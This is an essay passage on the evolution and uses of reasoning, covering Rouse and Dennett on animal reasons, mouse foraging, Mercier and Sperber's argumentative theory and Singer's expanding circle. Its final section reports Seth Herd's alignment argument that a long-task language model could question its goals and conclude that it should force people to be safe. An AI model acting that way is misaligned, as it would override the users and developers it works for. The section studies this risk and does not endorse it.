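Rouse also considers that Dennett could reply that once people have the practice of giving reasons, they can recognise reasons elsewhere, and these can be real even though only people can state them. Dennett points out that a view can be lovely even if nobody has seen it, whereas a person is a suspect only if someone suspects them. An animal's reasons could be like the loveliness of the view. Rouse accepts that evolutionary explanations pick out real patterns. But he argues that biologists find these patterns by holding an animal's way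 of life fixed and modelling one trait at a time, while the lineage may survive by giving up that way of life.

He adds that an explanation may apply to a population without giving any individual a reason. Suppose one in ten copies of a gene is the sickle-cell form and people pair at random. Then 18% of people have one copy of that form, which protects them against malaria, and 1% have two, which makes them ill. The protection explains why the sickle-cell form persists, but nobody has a reason to have two copies. This objection seems weaker than the one about the prairie dog, because Dennett can say that the illness is a side effect with no rationale of its own.

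### A mouse that cannot explain itself

In Vertechi and colleagues' experiment, trained mice left a water port after a few failures, regardless of how many rewards they had already received there. On Dennett's view, a mouse's reason to leave is that the other port has probably become active. This description predicts the mouse's behaviour better than a count of its past rewards does, so the pattern is real. Rouse could reply that "this port has gone off" and "time to move" fit the behaviour just as well.

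More experiments could narrow this down. If the internal signal that made the mouse leave also affected how hard it licked and how soon it returned, the best explanation would be that the signal represented the state of the port, which matters for all three behaviors. Rouse may therefore overstate how indeterminate an animal's reasons are. But knowing what the mouse represents wouldn't show that the mouse can justify it.

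Success does give the mouse some standard. A mouse that leaves after one failure may be lucky once, but over many trials it will get less water than a more patient mouse, so learning can correct it. This standard applies to the mouse's general policy and depends only on how much water it gets. People who played the video-game version can also criticise a single decision. A player might explain that she switched sides because she had missed twice. If told that two misses are common even on the active side, she can admit that she switched too soon, even though she happened to gain by it. Rouse seems right that success alone doesn't supply a standard for judging single decisions, but nothing in the comparison suggests that such a standard needs a completely new kind of mechanism.

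The player's explanation may also be false. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had affected them. If people often give reasons that didn't affect their choices, the ability to give reasons may have evolved for something other than guiding those choices.

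### Reasoning for an audience

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. Communication is useful, but speakers may lie or be wrong, so listeners benefit from caution. A speaker who isn't trusted can offer an argument, which listeners can check for themselves.

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" in a narrower sense than deliberation, for the ability to find and assess reasons for a conclusion. A rat that compares two routes at a junction deliberates, but it doesn't reason in this sense. Their theory is therefore compatible with planning having evolved to deal with complex environments. It competes with the view that explicit reasoning evolved for the same purpose, and the two suggest different expectations:

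| | Reasoning evolved for complex environments | Reasoning evolved for argument |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for reasons | People should look on both sides | People should mostly look on their own side |
| Checking arguments | People should check their own as carefully as others' | People should be stricter with others' |
| Thinking alone | It should usually correct mistakes | It should often reinforce a first opinion |
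| Discussing a disagreement | It should help mainly by pooling knowledge | It should help greatly, because each side checks the other |

A well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason tests the last two rows. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break it.

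David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that only 9% of students found the answer alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. This difference is too large to be explained only by larger groups being more likely to include someone who already knows the answer. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group of five has a 38% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of six has a 43% chance. Discussion must therefore have helped some groups in which nobody had the answer at first.

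Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the second row in 2016. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then to evaluate other people's answers and arguments. For one problem, they secretly presented a participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often if it was invalid, so they could find the fault but hadn't looked for it the first time.

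These results fit the argumentative theory well, but they don't establish why reasoning evolved. The theory of metareasoning offers another explanation for the second experiment. Rechecking an answer that people already believe is unlikely to change their choice, so they save effort by not doing it. An argument for a different answer conflicts with their belief, which gives them a good reason to think. The participants who rejected their own arguments believed they had given a different answer, so both theories predict what they did.

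The card puzzle is also unusual because its answer is easy to prove once found. Discussion may help much less when nobody can demonstrate who is right. People also solve some problems by reasoning alone, from arithmetic to planning a journey. Mercier and Sperber can reply that a lone thinker may anticipate objections, or that people later found other uses for an ability that evolved for argument. These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because it then allows for good reasoning both alone and in argument. The evidence that explicit reasoning works especially well in argument is stronger than the evidence that it evolved for argument.

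### Where an argument may lead

Whatever reasoning evolved for, people may use it to reach conclusions that natural selection did not favour. The philosopher Peter Singer argues this in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. For example, a herder benefits from counting her sheep, but the rules she uses to count also imply that there is no largest prime number, whether or not anyone benefits from that conclusion.

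Singer thinks something similar happened in ethics. People who live together have to defend their conduct to one another, and "because it's good for me" will not persuade anyone else, so they need reasons that others can share, such as that an action prevents suffering. But strangers and other animals also suffer, so someone who cares only about suffering within her own group needs a reason for stopping there. By following the argument, she may decide to help strangers who can never return the help, which selection would not normally favour. The ability to reason can still spread if its everyday benefits outweigh what people lose by acting on such conclusions.

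An obvious objection to Singer is that people stop following an argument when it suits them. Mercier and Sperber's evidence supports this for people who think alone, since they tend to look for reasons that favor their own side. But people find it harder to ignore an inconsistency when they argue with others, so the argumentative theory may support Singer's view as much as it weakens it.

A deeper difficulty is that consistency alone doesn't determine which belief a person should change. Someone who believes both that suffering matters wherever it occurs and that she owes strangers nothing can resolve the conflict by giving up either belief. Reasoning will widen her concern only if she is more attached to the general principle than to the exception, and cares enough about her conclusion to act on it. Singer therefore seems right that reasoning can widen a person's concern, but how often it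 does depends on motives that reasoning doesn't supply by itself.

### Reasoning about one's own goals

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, makes a related argument about future language models that carry out long tasks. Such a model has to divide its goal into smaller ones and keep track of what each is for. Suppose a user asks it to evaluate a product. After sorting the reviews into real and fake, the model asks itself why it sorted them and recalls that it was to evaluate the product. If it then asks why it is evaluating the product, it will probably answer that the user wanted this and hand over the results, but it could also go on to ask why it does what users want.

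Training leaves a network's goals imprecise, so a model may have good reason to clarify them, though Herd sees no benefit to it in questioning a goal that it fully understands. It might clarify its goals by imagining situations unlike any in its training. A model trained to be harmless could reason about what harmlessness would require if it were in charge, and conclude that it should force people to be safe. If it can store that conclusion in lasting memory, a single episode of reasoning could affect much of what it does afterwards. Singer hopes that following an argument will improve people's values, whereas Herd thinks it is very hard to predict what a model would conclude.

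Training on long tasks partly works against this, because a model that abandons its task earns no reward. Herd responds that this pressure fades once the model stops changing goals during training. So the pressure may be just strong enough to prevent goal changes during training, but too weak to prevent them in new situations.

On the opposing view, explicit reasoning remains subordinate to the heuristics that training produced. The same network writes every step of the reasoning, so its trained tendencies influence which questions come up, which answers seem acceptable and when to stop. They also influence whether a conclusion has any effect. A model might write that it has discovered its true goal and then carry on with the user's task, much as a person may accept Singer's argument and keep their money. (Ruthenis, by contrast, expects planning to overtake heuristics.)

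Herd is right only if a model starts questioning its goals while working, reaches an interpretation that its developers didn't intend, and acts on it. This could be rare and still matter. A model that questioned its goals in one task out of 10,000 would do so 100 times in a million tasks, though most of those episodes might not change its behavior. As of 2025, Herd had found anecdotes of models changing their stated goals in long conversations, but no experiments that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals.

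The opposing view is right only if trained tendencies guide the reasoning back to the intended goals, or stop the model from acting on other conclusions, even in situations that training never covered. That would be difficult, because these tendencies are heuristics, which are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Developers also train models to reason because they want the reasoning to change what the models do. A model that receives a vague instruction has to work out what the goal is before it can pursue it, so developers can't simply train it to reason only about how to pursue a goal and never about the goal itself.
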